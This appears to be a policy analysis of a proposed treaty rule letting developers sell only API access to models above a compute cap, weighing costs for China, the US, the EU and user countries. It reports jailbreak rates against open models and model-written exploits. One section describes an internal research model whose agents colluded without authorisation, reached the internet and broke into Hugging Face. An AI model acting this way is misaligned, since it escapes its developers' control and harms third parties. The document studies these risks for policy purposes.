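CFG put Mistral six to twelve months behind the leading American and Chinese developers, at a higher price per token, and the EU's share of the world's AI computing power at 5% to 6%. An API-only rule might improve this weak position. A European bank or ministry that wants to keep its data out of American and Chinese hands can now download Qwen or DeepSeek and run it locally. Under the rule, it could use new over-cap models only by sending requests to a provider's servers, and Mistral's are among the few that a European company controls. Mistral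 is building its own data centres but has far too few chips to serve the whole continent.

Mistral could no longer install over-cap models on customers' machines. The French army could use these models without sending sensitive work over the internet only if the rule let Mistral run a server inside a military site and counted that server as the developer's own. France would presumably insist on such a clause.

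Other Europeans see open models as protection against dependence on foreign suppliers. CFG partly agrees but warns that uncritical use of Chinese open weights replaces one dependency with another. It would rather the EU direct some of its roughly €2 trillion in annual public purchasing to European open-weight developers. A thousandth of that total would be €2 billion a year, more than the combined revenue of Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. CFG also favours making openness proportional to demonstrated safety and restricting access to the most capable models. A European government that followed this advice would object less to a restricted-use rule in principle than to a threshold based on compute alone.

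### Gains and losses compared

Sealed escrow would change the order of the three. The closed models of Anthropic and OpenAI would be locked away while published models stayed in circulation, so the strongest AI that anyone could lawfully run would be Chinese. American negotiators would be very unlikely to accept that, and could object on safety grounds alone. Deposit escrow without a ban on publication would be a very small burden for all three. The table assumes that the parties leave already published weights alone.

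| State | Likely loss under an API-only rule | Likely gain under an API-only rule | Under sealed escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Foreign computing power for its new models, some influence abroad and part of its case for open source | Its published models stay the best available for download, and rival open models stop too | Large relative gain, though its newest unpublished models are locked up |
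| United States | Business for hosting firms, startups and chip makers, and the aim of leading in open models | Closed labs face less competition, and few new Chinese over-cap models reach its market | By far the largest loss |
| France and the EU | Installation of Mistral's over-cap models on customers' machines, and new Chinese and American models to run at home | Some customers move to Mistral's servers | Loss of American services and of Mistral's unpublished models, with published ones as a fallback |

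## Effects on countries that use published weights

Most countries have no developer that could lose revenue under a restricted-use rule. Their ministries, banks and hospitals rely on models made abroad. They can currently pay a foreign company for access to its servers or download a published model and run it themselves. An API-only rule would remove the second option for any model over the cap whose weights were not already public.

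### What a country gains from its own copy

A government that holds a model's weights can run the model in a domestic data centre, or on machines with no internet connection, so that tax records or military files never leave the country. It can also train the model further on local texts. It has to pay for chips, electricity and staff, but usually owes the developer nothing. Its copy keeps working even if relations with the developer's government break down.

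Governments often describe these advantages as AI sovereignty, a loosely used term. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks government-backed AI projects worldwide. According to its report *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, most countries take sovereignty over models to mean the ability to run, modify and govern a model at home without depending on a foreign firm's API or licence terms. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop, finds that few governments expect to do without foreign technology. It suggests "AI agency" as a more practical name for what they want, and predicts that they will combine agreements for access to foreign models with some domestic capacity in case that access fails.

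A downloaded model can be partly insurance for a country that uses an American API every day, even if the model is weaker. Iran has to rely on downloaded models because American sanctions keep the big American labs from selling there. It mainly uses open-source models that it has adapted, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*.

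### National models built on foreign weights

In January 2026 the CNAS index listed 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China, including 50 language models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter post by a co-author of the index, reports that 40 of these projects disclose how they made their model. Seventeen trained one from scratch, 19 adapted an existing open-weight model, and four did both. The 23 projects that started from an existing model used 36 in total, since some used several.

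| Base model | Developer's country | Times used | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | United States | 14 | ALLaM (Saudi Arabia), Sahabat-AI (Indonesia), TAIDE (Taiwan), Krikri (Greece), Latam-GPT (Chile) |
| Mistral and Mixtral | France | 7 | Danish Foundation Models, BgGPT (Bulgaria), PLLuM (Poland) |
| Gemma (Google) | United States | 6 | Later versions of BgGPT |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | China | 5 | SEA-LION (Singapore), K2-Think (United Arab Emirates) |
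| Whisper (OpenAI) | United States | 3 | Projects that transcribe speech |

Before 2025, only Singapore's project used Qwen. Four more projects adopted it during 2025, one each quarter, with two in Thailand, one in Uganda and one in the UAE. By August 2026, CNAS (2026) had found Chinese models in use in six countries, including Egypt, though American models still made up three-fifths of the foreign base models.

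Countries adapt foreign models because it costs much less than training their own. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. Adapting it with 100 billion tokens of Polish or Greek text would take about one 150th as much computing. Some countries train models from scratch. CNAS counted 21 such projects in June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024, but most of those models are well behind the frontier.

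The formula used earlier for Kimi K3 gives rough training-compute estimates of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, 7 × 10^23 for the 8-billion-weight version, and 3.5 × 10^24 for the 32-billion-weight Qwen model that K2-Think is built on. A cap of 10^24 would cover the base models of the larger national projects but not those of many smaller ones, and a cap of 10^25 would cover hardly any. The projects could keep using their base models under either cap because the weights are already public.

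The rule would matter more for the next base model. Today, a country that waits about four months can usually download a model as good as the best closed one. If the weights of the strongest over-cap models were unpublished when the rule took effect, countries that wanted a downloadable model would have to wait for models under the cap to catch up. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues use, this would take about two years for every tenfold difference in training compute.

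Countries that use published weights could also face restrictions when they publish their own. Consensus Drift reports that 43 of the 50 model projects have released their weights in some form or plan to. If the rules counted a base model's compute toward the total for every model built on it, as Aguirre proposes, the UAE might not be allowed to publish a successor to K2-Think, even if its engineers had added very little compute.

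### The American order of June 2026

Governments have worried for some time that a foreign supplier might withdraw access. In February 2026, four months before the US government restricted a model, an article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, described many countries' AI projects as a hedge against the US changing the rules or using their dependence as leverage.

On Friday 12 June, the same week it released Fable 5 to the public, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to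 selected customers.

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone to be sure of complying with the US directive, although CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and replied that the method had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

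On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The department's letter did not mention Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that neither model needed an export licence any longer (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Foreign customers had been without Fable 5 for 18 days. In return for its "fragile truce" with the administration, Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

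*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The firm warned that the order covered tools that sent requests to Fable 5 through the API, as well as people logging in to Claude. Some companies had set these tools to adopt the newest model automatically. Meanwhile, OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the users of its own new model, according to *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026).

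Companies have also cut off foreign customers without a government order. In September 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls. The same month, Anthropic stopped selling to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate.

According to Stanford FSI, the June order made foreign governments worry much more about Washington holding a "kill switch" than about what Fable 5 could do. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes the former American official Saif Khan, who expects much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin. A later article in Lawfare argues that the loss of trust will be hard to repair despite the government's reversal, and notes that the Japanese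 lab Sakana advertised a new model as free of export-control risk. Sakana had a commercial interest in making that claim, and 18 days without one model did little lasting damage to most customers. But governments plan for worse cases than this one, and an order like it could not have stopped a copy of Kimi K3 running on a server in Jakarta.

### Prices, data and languages under an API-only rule

Under an API-only rule, each over-cap model would have only one seller, who could raise the price without losing customers to other hosts. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, finds that Chinese labs charge far less than their global competitors for high-end products, and low prices matter more to poor countries than to rich ones. But those labs are short of chips, so they might raise prices or turn customers away, and foreign governments could well be served last.

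The data would have to leave the user's control. Chatham House reports that concern about this already pushes governments towards domestic computing and open models, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies based in the United States to hand over data. If an American lab ran its model in Warsaw, Polish files would stay in Poland, but the lab would still be subject to American courts.

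The rules would have a limited effect on work in local languages. Countries could keep adapting over-cap models that were already public, since most of this work would stay below the MIRI draft's ceiling on further training. With newer models, a government would depend on the developer being willing to do the work or sell fine-tuning. Such arrangements are possible, as Morocco has a partnership with Mistral to develop models in Arabic, Darija and Amazigh. But a lab has less reason to spend engineers' time on a language with few paying customers, and the government might have to send the lab the training texts.

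### Countries without the chips

Many countries that use published weights could not run a strong model even if its developer published it. Epoch AI and CFG estimates suggest that all countries outside the United States, China and the EU, including Japan, India, Britain and the Gulf states, together have roughly 5% of the world's AI computing power.

A ministry could buy 24 H100s, enough to run Kimi K3, for about $750,000. Over four years the chips would cost about $190,000 a year, and electricity and a few engineers might add another $200,000 a year. At Moonshot's launch prices, a request with 2,000 tokens of input and 400 of output costs 1.2 cents. The ministry would have to handle about 90,000 such requests a day before running its own chips became cheaper than using Moonshot's API.

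Staff may be harder to find than chips. CFG notes that open weights come without the deployment systems, safety tools and compliance support that closed labs sell, and that Europe has fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each vacancy for advanced AI engineers. Poorer countries probably find it even harder to hire. Stanford FSI finds that many national AI projects lack clear funding and technical expertise. A government without these would get more use from a reliable API than from weights it cannot run, and would lose very little under an API-only rule.

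A country without chips still benefits when a developer publishes its weights. It can rent the model from a host in a third country that it trusts, and change hosts if the price rises or relations worsen. It could also afford to run smaller models itself. K2-Think has 32 billion weights and fits on a single H100, which costs about $31,000. The Stanford FSI memo says that countries have often not worked out which tasks need frontier AI and which can use something "good enough". A tax office that sorts letters could use a model under the cap, while a cyber-defence agency might need the best one available.

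### Dependence on Chinese weights

Countries that avoid American APIs by downloading Chinese models may only be replacing dependence on the United States with dependence on China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that open-weight distribution is a Chinese strategy to expand global dependence, and that "the monetization phase has begun". Its report compares the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which then cost billions of dollars to remove. Another article in Lawfare compares them to Ethiopia's telecoms network, which the country bought from Chinese suppliers without competitive bidding. Ethiopia then needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain its bargaining power.

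The comparison with a phone network is only partly right, because a network needs its maker's parts and updates, whereas a model file keeps working without Alibaba or Moonshot. A national project can also move to another base model by repeating its adaptation work, which is the cheap part of making a model. But the country still depends on the developer for the next version and its licence. Under the K3 licence, a national telecoms company that sold access to the model might have to sign an agreement with Moonshot.

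Beijing could also stop the next version from coming out. In October, Vivek Chilukuri argued in CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that China's draft export controls suggested it might move away from its longtime support for open-weight models, which could affect other countries' AI sovereignty. The Chinese government had already discussed options as severe as barring public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that regulators considered limiting foreign downloads of weights while letting overseas customers use the models, which would amount to China's own API-only rule.

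In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect China to release basic models freely, review frontier ones and confine the most sensitive to domestic use. Foreign users could not use the most sensitive models even through an API, so a treaty that guaranteed them hosted access would leave them better off than this arrangement.

If China did close its models, the six countries that had built on them would keep their copies but need a new base for later versions. The American supply may shrink too. Meta's Llama is the most popular base, but the company's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said its Muse Spark model was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form, Consensus Drift reports. Gemma, Mistral and the countries' own models would remain. CNAS has urged Washington to include carefully evaluated open-weight models in its AI exports, according to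 Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026). An API-only rule would prevent such exports for models above the cap.

The countries with the most to lose are those that can run a strong model themselves but have little to bargain with. In a memo, Stanford FSI discusses a deal in which the United States would guarantee access to frontier AI in return for safety and security commitments. It considers the deal most workable with countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, but adds that a country may be able to use this leverage only once before suppliers look elsewhere. The UAE, which is building a huge data centre with American companies, could probably get good terms. Uganda has a national project built on Qwen but much less to offer, so published weights may be its only dependable form of access.

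## Whether differences in risk justify the unequal burden

An API-only rule would burden developers that publish weights, and the countries that use those weights, more than it would burden closed labs. The unequal burden could still be fair if publishing a powerful model is more dangerous than selling access to it. A pollution limit costs a dirty factory more than a clean one, and few people think that is unfair. But the comparison holds only if publication adds much to the harm people could already do with closed models, stolen models or older copies.

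### What a developer can do after release

A closed lab that catches criminals using its model can refuse their requests, ban their accounts, fix the weakness they exploited or take the model offline, but a developer can do none of this to copies that people have downloaded. Developers of open models can still train them to decline harmful requests before release, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence explicitly prohibited.

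Tests of recent models support this. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government testers also found weak safeguards in open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI usually needed only to ask again. Kimi K3 helped British and American testers develop attacks without refusing, according to The Decoder.

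Open weights do not fully explain the Kimi result, however. The testers published it on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights, when Moonshot still controlled all public access to the model and could have filtered requests. An API-only rule would have let Moonshot add safeguards later but would not have required it to add any. If the purpose is to prevent misuse, the rule also needs a minimum standard for how developers screen and monitor their customers.

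### Anthropic's position on open weights

Anthropic says it opposes a ban on publishing model weights, though closed labs might be expected to favour one. In July 2026, amid reports that American officials might stop companies from using Chinese open models, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

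Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. Whether models are published hardly matters to that danger, since a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to the army. His second worry is cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that do not behave as their developers intended. He thinks open models potentially carry more of these risks, because developers cannot easily monitor or withdraw them. But he argues that banning American companies from using open models would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American companies.

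Anthropic instead supports keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei says the tests would have to be global to work, and that whether open models are riskier should be decided by testing, not in advance.

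An API-only rule tied to a compute cap settles in advance whether a developer may publish a model's weights. With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the rule would forbid a developer to publish Llama 3.1 405B for the first time today, even though smaller models that anyone can download have overtaken it. Under Anthropic's proposal, the developer could publish the weights if the model passed its tests.

The same tests would still affect open and closed developers differently. Inspectors could reasonably test a closed model with its filters and monitoring on, but they would have to test an open model assuming that somebody will remove its safeguards. Two models with the same ability to plan a cyberattack could therefore get different results. Open-weight developers would bear more of the burden, as they would under an API-only rule, but only when their models had shown dangerous abilities.

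In the statement, Amodei also responds to the open letter that Nvidia and other companies signed in defence of open weights. He agrees that open models increase competition and give customers more control, but doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology it may help attackers more, because a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

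### Misuse and theft of closed models

Closed labs also have customers who break their rules, and Anthropic has acknowledged earning money from them. Customers can also use fine-tuning services to weaken a closed model's safety training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which this took ten training examples and less than $0.20 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, though labs may have tightened these services since.

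Thieves could also steal a closed lab's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but warned that current security may not stop sophisticated attackers. A thief could remove the safeguards and, unlike a company, would have no reputation or legal position to protect. A stolen closed model could be more dangerous than a published one, because closed models are on average more capable.

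Gomes argues that restrictions may push use into places that nobody monitors. The evidence for this is indirect. Smugglers shipped at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and 69% of organisations in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. These cases show that people get around chip controls and workplace chatbot bans, but they are weaker evidence about a model whose weights the developer never publishes, since users cannot smuggle a file that only the developer has.

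The argument that criminals ignore bans is a good one against a law that forbids companies to use a model everyone can download, which is the kind of law Amodei was discussing. It is weaker against an API-only rule, which restricts the developer. If Moonshot never publishes a model, a criminal has to steal it, distil it or get past the checks on the API. But if one important publishing state stays outside the agreement, the argument becomes strong again, because criminals could download that state's models.

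So far there is little public evidence that open models have caused serious attacks. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's finding that, by 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, although its weights had been available for more than a month. (EconoTimes dated the release of the weights to October, but Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, date the model to August.) Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does so only somewhat, because a month is a short time and developers have no logs of models running on attackers' own machines. Misuse of closed models is easier to detect, so the known cases probably overstate closed models' share of misuse.

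The potential for harm is clearer. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Software makers could protect themselves by shipping fixes faster. They will need to do so even if an agreement stops future releases, because GLM-5.3 is already public.

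### How far open models trail closed ones

The danger of publishing a model depends partly on what closed models can already do. In its July study, AISI compared two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks. The easiest needed some technical background and the hardest needed more than ten years' experience. AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model attempted it ten times.

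On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On the 32-step network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. It treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than separate tasks. The networks also lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have.

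Later measurements give a similar range. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on an index of hacking ability in October. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index of general ability and counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached the open model's score.

| Measurement | Open model | Ability | Gap |
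|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |

Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open model came out. The general gap may also be wider than these tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may make open models look better than they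 are.

A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the previous best open model, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The leading American models averaged 76.2%.

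Under an API-only rule, a closed lab could keep selling a model that scores 76% while Moonshot could not publish one that scores 32%. That makes sense only if safeguards reduce misuse of the stronger model enough to outweigh its greater ability. They may well reduce it that much for an amateur, who will give up after a few refusals. They probably do less against a government agency with stolen accounts and time to experiment. Cost also matters to amateurs. A full run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

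### Who waits when a lab withholds a model

Supporters of restrictions often say that keeping weights private buys time for defenders. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, tests that idea with a mathematical model. A lab has a finished model that is useful for both attack and defence, and it chooses among four policies:

- keep the model on its own servers or limit who can use it
- give it to selected defenders for a while and then publish the weights
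- publish the weights at once with safeguards
- publish them at once with almost no safeguards.

Commey considers sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get, and a large number of separate defenders. If the lab withholds the model, sophisticated attackers and defenders look for a substitute, such as a stolen copy, a distilled model or a similar foreign one. Each group finds one at a constant yearly rate, written λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years. Access sooner counts for more than access later, at a discount rate ρ. A group's total access while the lab withholds the model is then:

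A = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

Commey's starting values for the yearly rate of finding a substitute are 0.95 for attackers (an average wait of 1.05 years) and 0.70 for defenders (1.43 years), with a discount rate, ρ, of 0.35. The formula gives attackers 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders 1.90. If the lab publishes at once, both groups get 1/ρ, or 2.86. Publication therefore adds 0.95 discounted years for defenders and 0.77 for sophisticated attackers. Whenever attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, withholding the model puts defenders at a relative disadvantage.

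Including opportunistic attackers changes the result, because they have almost no other way to get such a model and so gain the most from publication. With the same starting values, publication raises the chance of having the capability after one year by 50 percentage points for a defender, 39 points for a sophisticated attacker, and nearly 100 points for an opportunistic attacker.

Commey compares the policies overall with a score that combines the harm from misuse, the benefits of open models, such as privacy and competition, and a permanent penalty for weights that nobody can recall. A higher score is better. The table gives each policy's score at the starting values and the share of 2,048 combinations of values in which it scored best.

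| Policy | Score with starting values | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then publication | –1.07 | 31.3% |
| Publication with safeguards | –1.11 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | –1.46 | 18.3% |
| Publication with almost no safeguards | –1.96 | 6.8% |

An API-only rule would impose controlled access permanently, which is the best policy in 18% of the combinations. Commey chose the values as illustrations and nobody has measured the real ones, so this figure is not the probability that the rule is right. The share fell to 7.7% when Commey narrowed the ranges of values and rose to 32.3% when Commey widened them. The starting values also assume that publication brings much larger benefits than controlled access. Opportunistic misuse is probably the most important input. Controlled access was best 2.5% of the time in the quarter of combinations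 with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of the time in the quarter with the most.

An API-only rule would change the comparison because most defenders could buy access instead of waiting for a substitute. Commey's account of excluded defenders applies better to a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, than to one on general sale. Defenders would still have a problem when the API's safeguards block their requests, as happened to Hugging Face while it was investigating an intrusion. Hugging Face recommended that organisations keep a vetted model on their own machines for such cases. Commey suggests that a provider could instead verify emergency responders in advance and relax its safeguards for them.

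Commey also assumes that one lab withholds its model while others may publish theirs. A treaty would stop everyone from publishing over-cap models, which removes one of the main sources of substitutes. Suppose other developers' releases contribute 0.5 to each group's yearly rate. Without them, the rate falls to 0.45 for sophisticated attackers and 0.20 for defenders, and their average waits rise to 2.2 and 5 years. Attackers' discounted access falls from 2.09 to 1.61, but defenders' access falls further, from 1.90 to 1.04, so the attackers' lead roughly triples. The treaty would reduce dangerous access overall but make it more important that defenders can get the model through the API.

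Selected defenders would benefit from the extra time. Anthropic says the organisations to which it gave Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In Commey's model, such defenders need about five months on average to put protection in place. With the lower attacker rate of 0.45, their chance of finishing before attackers have the capability is 53% if a comparable open model arrives after four months, 70% if it arrives after seven, and 85% if none ever arrives.

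Commey warns against trusting labs' own views on these questions. A closed lab profits from restricting access but does not bear the harm when excluded defenders lose protection, so it may favour more restriction than is good for society. An open-weight developer may favour too little, since publication may bring it users and fame while other people bear the harm from misuse.

### The same rule or the same sacrifice

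People who agree on this evidence could still disagree about whether the rule is fair. On one view, a rule is fair if its terms are the same for everyone. An API-only rule meets that standard because it forbids both Anthropic and Moonshot to publish an over-cap model and lets both sell access to one. On another view, a fair rule requires everyone to give up about the same amount, as John Stuart Mill argued in 1848 when he defined fair taxation as equality of sacrifice. By that standard the API-only rule is clearly unfair, because in the worked examples it took 8% to 23% of what a closed lab had left for research, staff and profit, but 30% to 74% of an open-weight developer's gross profit.

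The first view cannot justify the API-only rule by itself, because several different rules would also apply equally to everyone on paper. The treaty that Miotti and Wasil drafted in 2023 would make every developer delete its over-cap models. Sealed escrow would stop every developer from running such models, and would hurt closed labs most. Drafters still have to explain why they chose the API-only rule, which happens to suit closed labs, and the only good answer is that it prevents more harm relative to the burden it imposes.

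Equal sacrifice has problems too. It protects a firm's existing business, however dangerous it is. If publishing a certain model would help thousands of people carry out cyberattacks, the publisher seems no more entitled to compensation for stopping than a factory is for no longer dumping waste in a river. The losses are also hard to compare, because Moonshot would lose money, Ai2 would lose its reason for training large models, and Uganda would lose its most dependable access to AI.

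Risk therefore justifies only some of the unequal burden. It justifies making a developer bear the losses from not publishing a model that would add substantially to the danger. It does not justify the extra burden of a badly drawn rule, such as a low compute threshold that catches harmless models or a ban on supervised copies in a customer's data centre. It also does not justify burdens on users. A tax office in Jakarta that runs its own model has not created the risk, and would lose its independence to prevent harm done by others.

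Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the fairness of restricted-use rules depends partly on who proposes them. If the United States proposed rules for open models without having any capable enough to fall under them, China could see the proposal as a pretext for holding back its AI industry. If both countries published frontier models, each would give up something comparable by accepting the rules. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, makes that a little easier to achieve than it was in July, but it is still about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

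### Loss of control inside a lab

The case for an API-only rule is mainly about misuse by people outside the lab. Many supporters of a compute cap fear instead that a very capable AI system will act against its developers' wishes and that the developers will be unable to stop it. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, is meant to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. A developer can lose control of a model before it has any customers, while staff are testing it or using it for research. An API-only rule would not prevent this, because it would only restrict where the weights go, and the developer could still use them internally.

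The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an example. According to Commey, OpenAI's investigation traced the attack mainly to IM1, an internal research model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. AI agents worked together without authorisation, gained internet access and broke in. Hugging Face's staff later had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. OpenAI would have complied fully with an API-only rule, because it had not published IM1's weights or sold access to the model.

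Loss of control is also likely to appear first at closed labs. They have the strongest models, and Raschka notes that they may have reached a given score privately well before releasing a model that matched it. If loss of control is the main fear, an API-only rule puts most of its burden on developers that are several months behind and does not restrict the leaders' internal work.

Publishing a model's weights could still make a loss of control worse. The developer of a closed model can shut down its servers if the model begins to behave dangerously, provided it has not already copied itself elsewhere. With a published model, thousands of people would have to stop running it, and some would refuse. Publication also makes a cap harder to enforce. If a published model above the cap could automate much of AI research, anyone with a copy and enough chips could use it to develop better training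 methods in secret.

An API-only rule helps with this only if inspectors also examine how the developer uses the model on its own servers, including how much computing power the lab devotes to internal use, whether its AI agents can reach the internet, and whether the model is doing research on its successor. These checks would fall mostly on closed labs, which use the most capable models internally and have the most secrets to protect. Sealed escrow would go further and stop internal use as well. A drafter who fears loss of control more than misuse should therefore want rules that burden closed labs at least as heavily as open-weight developers.

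## Whether the unequal burden would keep states out of an agreement

No world authority can force a state into a treaty, so a government that dislikes an API-only rule can refuse to sign. It may still sign a rule it thinks unfair if refusing would leave the country worse off. Economists who study environmental treaties use a test borrowed from research on price-fixing cartels, according to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026). An agreement lasts only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The results are usually discouraging, because a country that stays out can benefit from other countries' efforts without contributing, which economists call free riding.

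### When a state would join

For an agreement that includes a restricted-use rule, a state joins if

S + A + P − C ≥ O

S is the safety benefit the state gets as a member. A is the value of any access that comes with membership, such as chips or hosted models. P is what other members pay the state, and C is what the rules cost it. O is what the state expects to get outside the agreement, including any safety from other countries' restraint.

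Suppose two states are considering an API-only rule. One has only closed labs, and the other has firms that publish weights. Both value safety equally. The numbers below are invented.

- If both join, each gets a safety benefit of 10.
- The rule costs the closed-lab state 2 and the publishing state 8.
- If the closed-lab state adopts the rule alone, each state gets a safety benefit of only 3, and the publishing state gains another 4 because its firms pick up customers who want downloadable models.

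| | Closed-lab state | Publishing state |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |
| Closed-lab state adopts the rule alone | 1 | 7 |
| Both join | 8 | 2 |
| Both join, and the closed-lab state pays 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Both join under a milder rule, and the closed-lab state pays 2 | 6 | 7 |

The publishing state would rather have the agreement than nothing, but it does best if the other state goes ahead without it. The closed-lab state must pay it at least 5 to join, and could pay up to 7 without doing worse than it would alone.

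In the last row, the rule lets cloud partners keep copies of the weights, and this concession replaces part of the payment. It lowers the safety benefit to 9 but cuts the costs to 1 for the closed-lab state and 4 for the publishing state. A payment of 2 is then enough, which leaves the closed-lab state with 6 instead of 3. The closed-lab state does better by removing a part of the burden that adds little safety than by compensating the publishing state for it.

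The publishing state can ask for so much only because it expects the closed-lab state to go ahead regardless. If it believed that its refusal would end the project, it would be choosing between 2 and 0 and would join without payment. The closed-lab state would find it hard to make that threat believable, because it prefers 1 to 0 and would be tempted to go ahead anyway. Drafters could make the threat more believable with a clause that delays the treaty until the publishing state has ratified. But the publishing state, knowing that the treaty depended on it, might then demand an even split of the total gain, which would take a payment of 3.

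Unequal costs can help an agreement if members can pay each other. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), which applies treaty economics to space debris, cites research by Scott Barrett and Matthew McGinty suggesting that countries with different costs and benefits can sometimes form larger stable coalitions than identical ones. This is because a country that gains a lot has a reason to pay one that gains little to join, while identical countries have nothing to trade. But without payments or concessions, the state with the highest costs has the strongest reason to stay out.

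### One publisher outside the agreement

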